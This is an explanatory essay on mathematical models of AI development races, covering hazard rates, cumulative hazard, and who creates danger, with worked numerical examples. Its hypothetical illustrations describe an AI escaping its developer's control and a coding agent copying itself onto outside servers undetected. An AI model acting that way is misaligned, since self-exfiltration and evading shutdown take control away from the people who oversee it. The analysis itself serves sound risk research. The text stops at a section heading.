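# Race duration and cumulative hazard in AI development races

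## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI development race is a contest in which two or more developers, which may be companies or states, work toward the same advanced capability and each gains by arriving first. Researchers have modeled such races mathematically since at least 2013, mostly to find out how competition affects the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a very large and irreversible harm. The economist Li Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh define it as an event that permanently wipes out every firm's profits. In the most extreme case, an AI improves itself beyond human control and humanity does not survive.

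Suppose three companies race for two years, until one of them finishes its system and puts it to use. On one view, nearly all the danger came on the last day, when the winner switched on something far more powerful than anything before it, whereas none of the unfinished prototypes could have ended the world. On the other view, the danger ran through both years, because all three companies, including the two that never finished, were training and using systems that could have gone badly wrong on any day. The last day is then only one of about 730, and a four-year race is worse than a two-year one, other things equal.

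Race duration is the time from the start of the race until a developer finishes, everyone stops, or a catastrophe ends it. The second view gives people a reason to want a short race, but those who hold the first view have no such reason and may well want a long one.

### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

Modellers use hazard analysis, which comes from the study of mortality and machine failure, to compare a one-time danger with one that lasts for years. The hazard rate at any moment is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative hazard, written H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. If the rate is constant, H is the rate times the number of months. The probability of catastrophe in the period is 1 − e^(−H).

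In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) converts a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year into H = 0.12, which is a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because each month's hazard matters only if the earlier months passed safely. At 99 percent a month, the probability of surviving all twelve is about 0.89. H and the probability are nearly equal when the danger is small, but they diverge when it is large because H can exceed 1 and a probability can't.

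H is useful because cumulative hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added. The cumulative hazard over two years is the first year's plus the second's, and the hazards from separate companies add in the same way. Nobody has measured a hazard rate for AI catastrophe, and the rates in the models are judgments or illustrations.

### Who creates the danger

Models of AI races differ in whose systems can cause the catastrophe. Three assumptions are common, and we can illustrate each with an accident involving the same three companies, A, B and C.

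In a winner-only model, only the system of the developer that finishes first can cause the catastrophe. For example, company A finishes in month 24 and gives its system control of its data centres and much of its customers' business. By the time it becomes clear that the system pursues goals nobody intended, nobody can switch it off. B and C have no system strong enough to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds its model on this assumption. A footnote addresses the worry about a careless team that is behind by pointing out that a team that gets to a disastrous AI first by skimping on precautions has thereby won the race. The assumption therefore restricts who can be dangerous less than it first appears to, but it does rule out a catastrophe from a system that is still short of the finish line.

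The only danger in such a model is the launch risk, the probability that the winner's finished system causes a catastrophe when it is put to use. Launch risk is a single probability rather than a monthly rate. Armstrong and colleagues define it as 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety precautions on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also reasons about one launch event, but he concedes that there may instead be a gradual series of advances and deployments. He expects the structure of his argument to carry over to that case. The concession matters for the question of race duration because a launch that stretches over many months starts to resemble a period with a hazard rate, whose length affects the total risk.

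In a frontier-hazard model, the hazard at each moment depends on the most advanced system, whoever owns it. Here the accident comes in month 14, when B happens to be ahead. One of B's training runs produces a model that can rapidly improve itself, and it escapes B's control before B has sold anything. B might never have won the race, and C's being almost as far along made no difference to the risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold, and only the leader's position determines whether that has happened. A follower who later reaches a level that the leader has already passed safely adds no new risk.

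In an every-contestant model, each developer adds to the hazard while it is in the race. Suppose C is in third place and short of security staff. In month nine, one of its internal coding agents copies itself onto outside servers, and nobody finds all the copies. The other two kinds of model would leave out this accident, because C was never going to finish first and its system was never the most advanced. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an every-contestant model in which a catastrophe can start at any of three labs and destroys what all three stood to gain.

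The frontier view and the every-contestant view differ mainly on whether danger depends on the level of capability or on the particular system and the people who made it. If all systems at a given level behave much alike, the first safe arrival shows that the level is safe, and later arrivals add little risk. If safety depends on how carefully a company trained its model and guarded its servers, each arrival carries its own risk. It also matters how bad an event has to be to count. Overpowering all of humanity's defences presumably takes one of the strongest systems in existence, which favours a focus on the leader. The lower the threshold, the more plausible it is that a third-place company's system could cause an event that counts.

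With a hazard of 1 percent a month over the two-year race, the assumptions give very different results. If only the frontier matters, H is 0.24 by the end, a probability of about 21 percent, regardless of the number of companies. If each of the three companies adds its own 1 percent, H is 0.72 and the probability is about 51 percent. In a winner-only model, the two years add nothing to H, and the risk depends entirely on the launch.

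The 51 percent also depends on how much hazard one more contestant is assumed to add. A modeller can fix the hazard per company, so that a fourth company adds as much as each of the first three. Or the modeller can fix the whole industry's hazard at a given research effort and divide it among the companies, as Gan does in his main calibration. Policy proposals also involve such choices, usually unstated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each frontier company may incur per month, with 1 percent as its example. A cap per company makes most sense if each company contributes its own hazard.

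### State hazard and step hazard

Danger can build up with time or with progress, which is a separate matter from who creates it. The terms for this distinction come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger from having systems of a given capability in existence, and it grows with the time spent at that level. Step hazard is the danger from advancing to a more capable system, and it grows with the capability gained.

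Bostrom has since offered an everyday example, though he uses it to argue about when to launch superintelligence. A patient with severe heart disease faces a state hazard, a small daily risk of a fatal attack that accumulates over time. A bypass operation is a step hazard, a much larger risk that the patient takes once. The number of months the patient goes untreated strongly affects the total risk from the disease but doesn't directly affect the risk from the operation.

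The same point in symbols: let F be the capability of a system and v the speed at which F rises. Leaving safety research aside for a moment, Gan writes the hazard rate as

h(F) + k(F) × v

where h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Now add this up over a whole race. The state part comes to h(F) times the months spent at each level, so it grows if the race slows down. In the step part, speed multiplied by time is just the capability gained, and time drops out. A race from the same start to the same finish covers the same ground whether it takes one year or four. If the contestants take twice as long over every stretch, the state part doubles and the step part stays where it was. This is why race duration matters directly only for state hazard.

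It can still matter indirectly for both, because safety learning (growth in safety knowledge that lowers the hazard of later systems) takes time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues for delay because more years before the first superintelligence would allow more work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), and so make the spike in risk smaller when it arrives. Similarly, the heart patient might do well to wait for a better surgeon, but the disease may progress faster than the surgeon improves. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* therefore finds no general presumption for or against prolonging a risky transition.

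The use of these terms has shifted. EA Forum names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* classes superintelligence the same way. In both, a typical state risk is something like an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Waiting therefore adds risk from dangers other than AI. In some of the models of 2026, however, existing AI systems are also a source of state hazard. Gan's reason is that a model in use may do things its developers never wanted, and each further month of use is another chance for that to happen. Anyone who thinks instead that today's systems are harmless until someone takes the next step has much less reason to worry about a long race as such.

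Economists who agree on who creates the danger can still disagree about whether it ends when development stops, and Fudenberg and Koh have modeled both cases. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have built. Each firm also advances at one fixed speed until it stops, so its time in the race determines its level of technology. A longer race is more dangerous because it goes further, and the model can't show what would happen if firms took longer to reach the same level. A few weeks later, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tied the hazard to the gap between the most advanced system and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. As long as the most advanced system is above the threshold, existing systems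 keep generating danger even if nobody trains anything new.

### Decisive finish and universal pause

If danger does accumulate during a race, one can try to reach the end of it sooner or to stop everyone before the end.

A finish is decisive if the other contestants stop adding hazard after it. Suppose A finishes safely in month 24 and B and C go on training for another year. The race may be over commercially, but B and C are as dangerous as before. A's finish is decisive only if something makes them stop or makes their systems harmless. Gan counts hazard only up to the finish, and so assumes that the danger ends there. He suggests this is justified because an AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, if it is still under control, can help align its successors. That is a stronger reason to expect the winner's next systems to be safe than a rival's, unless the winner shares what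 it has learned and the rival uses it.

A universal pause is a halt to capability research that binds every contestant but lets safety research continue. It must bind everyone because a company that stops alone leaves its rivals running, and on the frontier view, a laggard that drops out doesn't lower the hazard. Heads of leading companies have set the same condition for their support. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would call for a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A pause brings step hazard to zero while it lasts, but state hazard continues because existing systems remain.

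Pacing is a milder measure that means advancing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction, which may be the United States alone or a group of countries. Rivals outside the jurisdiction may not slow down. Contestants who do slow down spend more months at each capability level, which adds state hazard but also gives them more time for safety learning.

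If only the winner's launch can cause a catastrophe, extra months of racing do no harm in themselves, and the natural advice is to reduce the pressure that makes the winner careless. If existing systems add hazard every month, whether at the frontier or at every contestant, a decisive finish or a universal pause becomes attractive because it shortens the exposure.

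## Theory: models in which only the winner can cause a catastrophe

The standard example of a winner-only model is the one Armstrong and colleagues published as a report in 2013 and in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. In it, competition raises the risk of catastrophe because teams give up precautions to get ahead of one another. This mechanism, the precaution channel, does not depend on any hazard during the race.

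### How teams trade safety for the lead

The model has n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so adding safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

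The size of μ determines how much dropping precautions improves a team's chance of winning. A team that drops all its precautions gains exactly one point. If μ is 10, capabilities range from 0 to 10, and one point rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions always beats a fully careful one, regardless of their capabilities.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − E if a rival succeeds, where E is the enmity between teams. At E = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at E = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

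Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n.

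If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Turning a rival's win into its own raises its payoff by s × E, so the expected gain is εsE/μ. The probability of disaster also rises by ε, but only in the cases where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(En). If μ/(En) is greater than 1, the teams choose total safety.

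If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', the stronger teams can be more cautious, and the equilibrium is s = x/(En − E + 1).

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake a leader with safety level s only by lowering its own safety level below s − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − E)s. The leader is secure once these two values are equal, at s = Δ/E.

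The table gives the equilibria and the resulting disaster probabilities for values of μ between E and En. The last two columns use μ = 1 and E = 0.8.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Disaster probability | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | μ/(En) | 1 − μ/(En) | 37.5% | 75% |
| Own capability | x/(En − E + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(En − E + 1)) | 63% | 80% |
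| All capabilities | Δ/E | 1 − μ/(E(n + 1)) + (μ − E)^(n+1)/(E(n + 1)μ^n) | 59% | 79% |

The percentages are averages over all the capabilities the teams might draw. For a single race, let team A have a capability of 0.9 and team B 0.6, again with μ = 1 and E = 0.8.

If neither A nor B knows any capabilities, both choose a safety level of 1/(0.8 × 2) = 0.625. A scores 0.275 and B scores −0.025, so A wins and launches an AI with a 37.5 percent chance of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 and B chooses 0.33. A wins again, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the gap is 0.3 and A chooses 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the chance of disaster is 62.5 percent. To match A's score, B would have to cut its own safety to 0.075, and winning would then be worth no more to B than A's success (0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075). If B's capability were 0.8,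 the gap would be only 0.1 and the chance of disaster from A's AI would be 87.5 percent.

Team A wins in every version. It would also have won if both teams had chosen total safety, so the only effect of giving up precautions was to make a catastrophe more likely.

Lowering enmity (E) from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the average risk with two teams to 0, 56 and 42 percent. Adding teams usually increases the risk, as the last column shows, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill counts for much more than carelessness. At E = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and only about 1.3 percent with five. In that situation only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

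### Why the length of the race drops out

None of these formulas contains a date or a duration, and "first" means "with the highest score". If A and B needed ten years to finish instead of one, A's launch risk with public capabilities would still be 62.5 percent. B could work at a safety level of 0.075 for the whole decade without harming anyone, because B never launches anything. B's low safety level affects the risk only because A has to respond to it.

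Speed is dangerous in this model only because teams gain it by taking fewer precautions. If cheaper chips let every team finish in half the time at the same safety level, the risk would not change.

Armstrong and colleagues mention time once, in their conclusion. They write that if the race takes some time, there is a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly, the others respond, and this continues until they reach the equilibrium. Taken literally, that would be a duration effect, since a race that ended early would end before the teams had made all their cuts. But the model specifies only the end point of the ratchet, not how long the teams take to reach it. Even if the ratchet were slow, all the danger would still come from the launch.

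There is reason to think the precaution channel operates today, but little evidence of how large its effect is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and countries may face a similar trade-off. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

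*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes another harm of racing, the loss of time to learn about safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this out because a team can always achieve total safety by giving up one point of score, without waiting for anyone to discover how. When safety does take time to learn, a longer race can be safer even if only the winner can cause a catastrophe.

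### Arrival time and doom risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how industry structure affects the precaution channel. In the model, firms race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival.

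The model distinguishes the expected arrival time of AGI from the conditional doom risk, which is the probability of doom given that AGI has arrived. The two can move independently in the model, although people who worry about racing often treat an early arrival as a sign of high risk. Two ways of bringing AGI forward illustrate this independence.

The first is fragmentation, which means dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the conditional risk of doom rises.

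The alternative is to give each firm more resources. This also always brings arrival forward, but its effect on doom risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can lower the risk. As a purely illustrative example, suppose a firm spends 6 units on speed and 4 on safety, then receives another 5. With few competitors, it might move to 8 and 7, which is both faster and safer. In a crowded market, it might move to 12 and 3, which is faster but less safe. AGI comes sooner in both cases, so a shorter race can be either safer or more dangerous.

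A firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below the critical market size and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains why: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would suffer as much from a catastrophe caused by a rival as from one it caused itself.

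Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to everyone else, a catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, and the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent whoever wins. A firm's expected payoff from winning is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0. But if it withdraws and a rival wins, its expected payoff is −0.6, so racing is the better choice. Withdrawing would make sense only if it prevented AGI or made the eventual winner more careful.

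Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment even though both acknowledge that it could end in a global catastrophe. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that they would wait. Tan argues that ruin would hit both rivals whoever deployed first, so it cancels out when each compares deploying now with letting the other deploy first.

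Commitments can help when no firm can slow down alone. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can convincingly promise to spend more on safety induces its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that puts safety first can also make private firms more cautious, while offering a safer route to AGI itself. Both measures would lengthen the race, but their benefit comes from shifting resources to safety.

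The model makes the risk of catastrophe conditional on AGI's arrival, which implies that only the safety choice of the first firm to reach AGI directly affects the risk. The other firms matter because they make that firm hurry. Fudenberg and Koh read the model in much the same way, as Armstrong and colleagues' static game with market structure added. The years before arrival carry no hazard of their own in the model.

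### When the loser's safety also counts

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the 2013 model to a race between two states for a powerful military technology. A state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety level, but luck now plays a part. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

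where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a lead turns into a win. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 82 percent at m = 5 and 95 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, and the original model returns.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy is safer than openness. When capabilities are public, rivals who are far apart learn that there is little point in racing, while close rivals learn that a small cut in safety could decide the outcome. In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, secrecy is safer than openness only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United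 States rushed to build missiles. By the time the Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4.

In the basic version, only the winner's safety counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues then relax this, on the grounds that real races often proceed through a series of tests and each test may carry some risk. In the Space Race, for instance, an American satellite test failed in December 1957, shortly before another succeeded. They replace the winner's safety level with a weighted average:

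ŝ = γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

The disaster probability is 1 − ŝ. The winner's weight γ ranges from 0.5, where both sides count equally, to 1, where the loser is irrelevant, as before.

They find that the larger the loser's share, the more dangerous the race. When neither state knows its capability and the higher score always wins, the equilibrium safety level is

s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − E)] / (2E)

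or 1 if that is lower. With the earlier values of μ = 1 and E = 0.8, the disaster probability is 37.5 percent at γ = 1, 50 percent at γ = 0.75 and 62.5 percent at γ = 0.5.

The increase in risk comes from the states choosing less safety. Counting the loser's safety adds no risk by itself, because both states choose the same safety level in this case and the weighted average equals that level whatever the weights. They choose less because a state's own precautions now protect the outcome with weight γ if it wins and 1 − γ if it loses, and at high enmity it cares very little about protecting a rival's success. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, and it disappears as enmity approaches zero.

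When states do know something about their capabilities, there is also a selection effect. In the public case, for example, the loser is usually the weaker side and has usually cut more safety to keep up, so giving it more weight lowers average safety. That case was too complicated to solve by formula, but in simulations at moderate and high decisiveness, the risk rose steadily as the loser's share grew.

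None of this is a duration effect, even though the motivation is a series of tests spread over time. The formula does not include the number of tests or months, so two failed launches in one year give the same ŝ as twenty over ten years if the safety levels and γ are the same. The weights also add up to one, so the loser's safety partly replaces the winner's. If the winner's safety level is 0.5, the loser's is 0.9 and γ is 0.75, then ŝ is 0.6, and the disaster probability is 40 percent instead of the 50 percent that the winner alone would produce. A loser who is safer than the winner therefore reduces the risk, whereas in an every-contestant model a contestant can at best add nothing to H, given the others' behaviour.

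A modeler could let γ fall as the race gets longer, on the theory that the loser then has time for more tests. At given safety levels, the probability of disaster would still never exceed that of the less careful side, however long the race lasted, whereas cumulative hazard has no such limit.

### When the winner-only assumption is reasonable

The assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe requires that unfinished systems cannot cause one and that the race ends when one group finishes. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) states the second condition, that all other groups stop once one succeeds, when he contrasts his model with that of Armstrong and colleagues.

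The assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe fits well with the fear, held by some physicists during the Second World War, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A laboratory without a working bomb could not have done so, no matter how careless it was or how many years it worked. The danger came from the first explosion, so it depended on the judgment of whoever got that far. But the race continued after the first bomb, and that bomb's success did not prevent mistakes in later designs. Polborn recounts that an early hydrogen bomb test had two and a half times the yield its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged how one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel would behave.

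For AI, the assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe is most plausible if capability jumps sharply at the end, so that the last prototype is still harmless but the finished system is strong enough to make rivals irrelevant. It is much less plausible if progress is gradual and several companies reach dangerous capabilities within months of one another.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe affects how teams behave as well as which accidents count. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with no information, a team that cuts its safety adds to the risk of catastrophe only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Adding teams therefore gives each one less reason to be careful, which is why risk rises with n.

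Polborn makes the opposite assumption. Every player in his model ends up with a working product, and the least careful player sets the risk for all of them. A player who loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's therefore bears the extra risk whether or not it wins. The benefit of loosening them is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. As long as the players value victory much less than they fear catastrophe, two players are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness.

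Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model in which adding firms raises the risk of catastrophe. The two models differ in other respects, so the reversal isn't due only to whose safety counts. Still, advice to merge companies or keep out new ones depends on an assumption about who can cause the disaster, and a policymaker who takes that advice from a winner-only model also accepts that only the winner can. Gan models a race in which every contestant can cause a catastrophe, and finds that if each lab carries its own fixed hazard, total risk rises with the number of labs even where each lab slows down.

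The winner-only models leave out accidents during the race. Workers at a germ laboratory can become infected whether or not the laboratory is ahead of its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of about one accidental infection per 100 full-time person-years in high-security American laboratories. At that rate, a laboratory with 100 full-time workers would have an average of one infection a year, and two such laboratories racing for two years would have an average of four in total, whichever one wins.

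## Theory: how race length matters when every contestant adds hazard

The figure of four infections assumes that two laboratories race for exactly two years. A real race ends when someone finishes, so nobody knows its length in advance, and it is shorter if the contestants are faster or more numerous. A model in which every contestant adds hazard must therefore also model how long races last. Economists have done this since the late 1970s for firms racing to win a patent.

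### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considers n identical firms competing for a prize that goes only to the first to make a discovery. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and spending more gives it a higher finishing rate h, which stays the same for the whole race. This rate is the chance per month that the firm makes the discovery, given that it has not made it yet. Mathematically, h is a hazard rate, except that the event is a success.

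If the firms work independently at constant rates, the first discovery comes at the total rate L = h₁ + … + hₙ, and the average wait for it is 1/L. Firm i's chance of finishing first is its share of the total, hᵢ/L. A single firm with a finishing rate of 2 percent a month takes 50 months on average, while the first of three such firms to finish takes 16.7 months.

Loury finds that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but the first discovery still comes sooner because the newcomer's research outweighs the cuts by everyone else. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, instead assume that firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost until one of them wins. A rival's success therefore ends a firm's spending as well as its chance of the prize. Under this assumption, each firm spends more when it has more rivals, the reverse of Loury's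 result, but adding firms still shortens the race.

### An accident before the finish

A firm in these models risks only its money. We can add danger by giving each developer a second constant rate, m, at which it causes a catastrophe that ends the race for everyone. M is the total accident rate across all developers.

The race is still running at time t only if nobody has finished and nobody has caused a catastrophe, which has probability e^(−(M+L)t). The chance that a catastrophe ends it in the next short interval dt is M dt times that. Adding up over all possible times gives

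probability of catastrophe before anyone finishes = M/(M + L)

expected race duration = 1/(M + L)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers A, B and C each finish at a rate of 2 percent a month and cause a catastrophe at a rate of 0.5 percent a month. Then L is 6 percent a month, M is 1.5 percent a month, and the risk of catastrophe is 1.5/7.5 = 20 percent. The race lasts 13.3 months on average, and each developer has a 26.7 percent chance of winning and a 6.7 percent chance of causing the catastrophe.

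Race lengths vary widely around the average. Half of such races end within about nine months, and about one in six is still going after two years. If the race were certain to last 16.7 months unless a catastrophe ended it earlier, H would be 0.25 and the risk 22 percent. With random lengths, the risk is 20 percent, because the probability 1 − e^(−H) rises more slowly as H grows, so unusually long races raise the risk less than unusually short ones lower it.

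Duration alone is a poor guide to safety here, because a catastrophe also ends a race. If M doubles to 3 percent and the developers work no faster, the average race shortens from 13.3 months to 11.1, while the risk of catastrophe rises to 33.3 percent.

### Doubling the speed

Now suppose all three developers double their finishing rates. What happens to the risk depends on what happens to their accident rates.

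| Finishing rates | Accident rates | L (per month) | M (per month) | Expected duration | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 6% | 1.5% | 13.3 months | 20% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 12% | 1.5% | 7.4 months | 11.1% |
| Doubled | Doubled | 12% | 3% | 6.7 months | 20% |
| Doubled | Quadrupled | 12% | 6% | 5.6 months | 33.3% |

Only one of the faster cases makes the race safer, although all of them shorten it. Dividing the top and bottom of M/(M + L) by L shows that the risk depends only on M/L, the expected number of accidents per finish. Shortening the race therefore reduces the risk only if accident rates rise proportionally less than speed.

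When developers go twice as fast, their state hazard per month stays the same and their step hazard per month doubles. If each developer's monthly hazard of 0.5 percent is half state and half step, doubling the speed raises it to 0.75 percent, but the race is shorter and the total risk falls from 20 to 15.8 percent. Further acceleration brings the total risk closer to 11.1 percent but never below it, because going faster doesn't reduce the step hazard accumulated over the whole race.

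If state and step hazard are the only hazards, going faster can't make the race more dangerous. Gan finds the same in a much more detailed model when he switches off safety learning. His calibration has state and step hazard contributing equally at full speed. Without safety learning, slowing down only adds exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would choose to slow down.

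So speed is dangerous in itself only if accident rates rise more than in proportion to it. That could happen because faster developers have less time to learn about safety, or because they gain speed by dropping precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the second reason as a race of W development steps. Participants who follow safety procedures pay a cost and move at speed 1. Those who skip them pay nothing, move at a speed above 1, and run a risk of disaster. If following the procedures reduces the accident rate to zero, skipping them can't make the race safer, however much sooner it ends.

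I expect most real speedups to be mixtures. Giving the same careful team more chips would move a developer toward the second row of the table, and cancelling tests would move it toward the fourth. We can't tell these changes apart from the average length of the race.

### One more contestant

Adding a fourth developer, D, with the same rates as the others raises L to 8 percent and M to 2 percent. The race shortens to 10 months, and the risk stays at 20 percent because the earlier finish offsets the hazard D adds. If A raced alone, the race would take 40 months on average and still carry a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

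If D is slow, with a monthly finishing rate of only 0.5 percent and the usual 0.5 percent accident rate, it is as likely to destroy everything as to win. The combined finishing rate L is then 6.5 percent and the combined accident rate M is 2 percent. The risk rises to 23.5 percent, even though the race is shorter than before, at 11.8 months.

A newcomer's effect on the race depends on its solo risk, which is the chance that it would cause a catastrophe before finishing if it raced alone. The risk of the whole race is the average of the developers' solo risks, weighted by the sum of each developer's finishing and accident rates. The slow D has a solo risk of 50 percent, so it raises the average from 20 percent. A slow developer can lower the average if its accident rate is low enough. If D had a finishing rate of 0.5 percent a month and an accident rate of 0.05 percent, its solo risk would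 be 9 percent and its entry would lower the total slightly, to 19.3 percent.

The answer changes if only the most advanced system is dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. Suppose the frontier has a constant hazard of 1.5 percent a month, regardless of how many developers there are. Adding a fourth developer as fast as the others raises L but not M, so the risk falls from 20 to 15.8 percent.

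All of this holds the original developers' behaviour fixed, but in the patent-race models they react to D. In Loury's version they slow down. If all four developers in the example end up 10 percent slower than the original three were, with accident rates unchanged at 0.5 percent, the risk is 21.7 percent. In Lee and Wilde's version they speed up, and a 10 percent increase in speed with the same accident rates gives a risk of 18.5 percent. But if accident rates rise with the square of speed, slowing down gives the lower risk, at 18.4 percent, compared with 21.6 percent when the developers speed up.

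AI companies have costs of both kinds, so we can't tell from theory alone which reaction to expect. One case from another field suggests they would speed up. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project stepped up its pace and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 (Doraszelski, 2003, *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*).

Developers may also change how careful they are. In Polborn's model, as in the formula, adding an identical player does not change the risk if the level of care stays the same, but players become more careful as their number grows. In his numerical example, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and small advantages usually decide the contest. His equation shows the risk falling from about 42 percent with two players to 32 percent with five.

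### Adding the launch

A race can have both kinds of danger, from every contestant along the way and from the winner's system at the end. If q is the launch risk, then

probability of surviving race and launch = L/(M + L) × (1 − q)

With a launch risk of 10 percent, the original three developers have a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent chance of both finishing the race without an accident and launching safely. Doubling their speed with unchanged accident rates raises the first factor to 0.889, which improves the overall chance unless the launch risk rises above 19 percent. Even an instant race, which would have no hazard before launch, would be worse than the original if its launch risk were above 28 percent.

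Slowing down also helps only if it lowers the total risk. If the developers go 10 percent slower and their accident rates don't change, the launch risk has to fall from 10 to 8 percent to make up for the longer exposure. If they halve their speed, even a risk-free launch can't make up for it, because the chance of getting through the race drops to 66.7 percent, below the original 72 percent chance of getting through both the race and the launch. If accident rates fall in proportion to speed, the longer race adds no risk, so any reduction in launch risk lowers the total.

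These thresholds depend heavily on how dangerous the race is compared with the launch. If accident rates are a tenth as high, at 0.05 percent a month for each developer, doubling the speed stops reducing total risk once the launch risk exceeds 11.1 percent rather than 19 percent, because a faster finish removes very little hazard from the race. Arguing for speed on safety grounds therefore requires a fairly high estimate of the danger from unfinished systems. Anyone who thinks nearly all the danger is in the launch should be willing to give up a lot of speed for a small improvement in q.

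Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and raises the conditional risk of doom. Their model has no hazard in the years before AGI, so earlier arrival does not reduce risk. The formula also accounts for the hazard avoided by arriving sooner. In the three-developer example with fixed accident rates, a 10 percent rise in total speed would offset an increase in launch risk from 10 to 11.6 percent. If fragmentation produced the same rise in speed but pushed launch risk to 12 percent, overall risk would still increase.

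When developers' launch risks differ, q is the average of those risks, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. Suppose only A doubles its speed by cutting back final testing, which raises its launch risk from 10 to 30 percent. The chance of an accident during the race falls from 20 to 15.8 percent, but the total chance of survival drops from 72 to 67.4 percent. A's chance of winning and launching safely rises from 24 to 29.5 percent. A developer that looked only at its own chance of success would make this change, and could truthfully tell the public that it had shortened the race and made the period before launch safer.

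### Rates that change during the race

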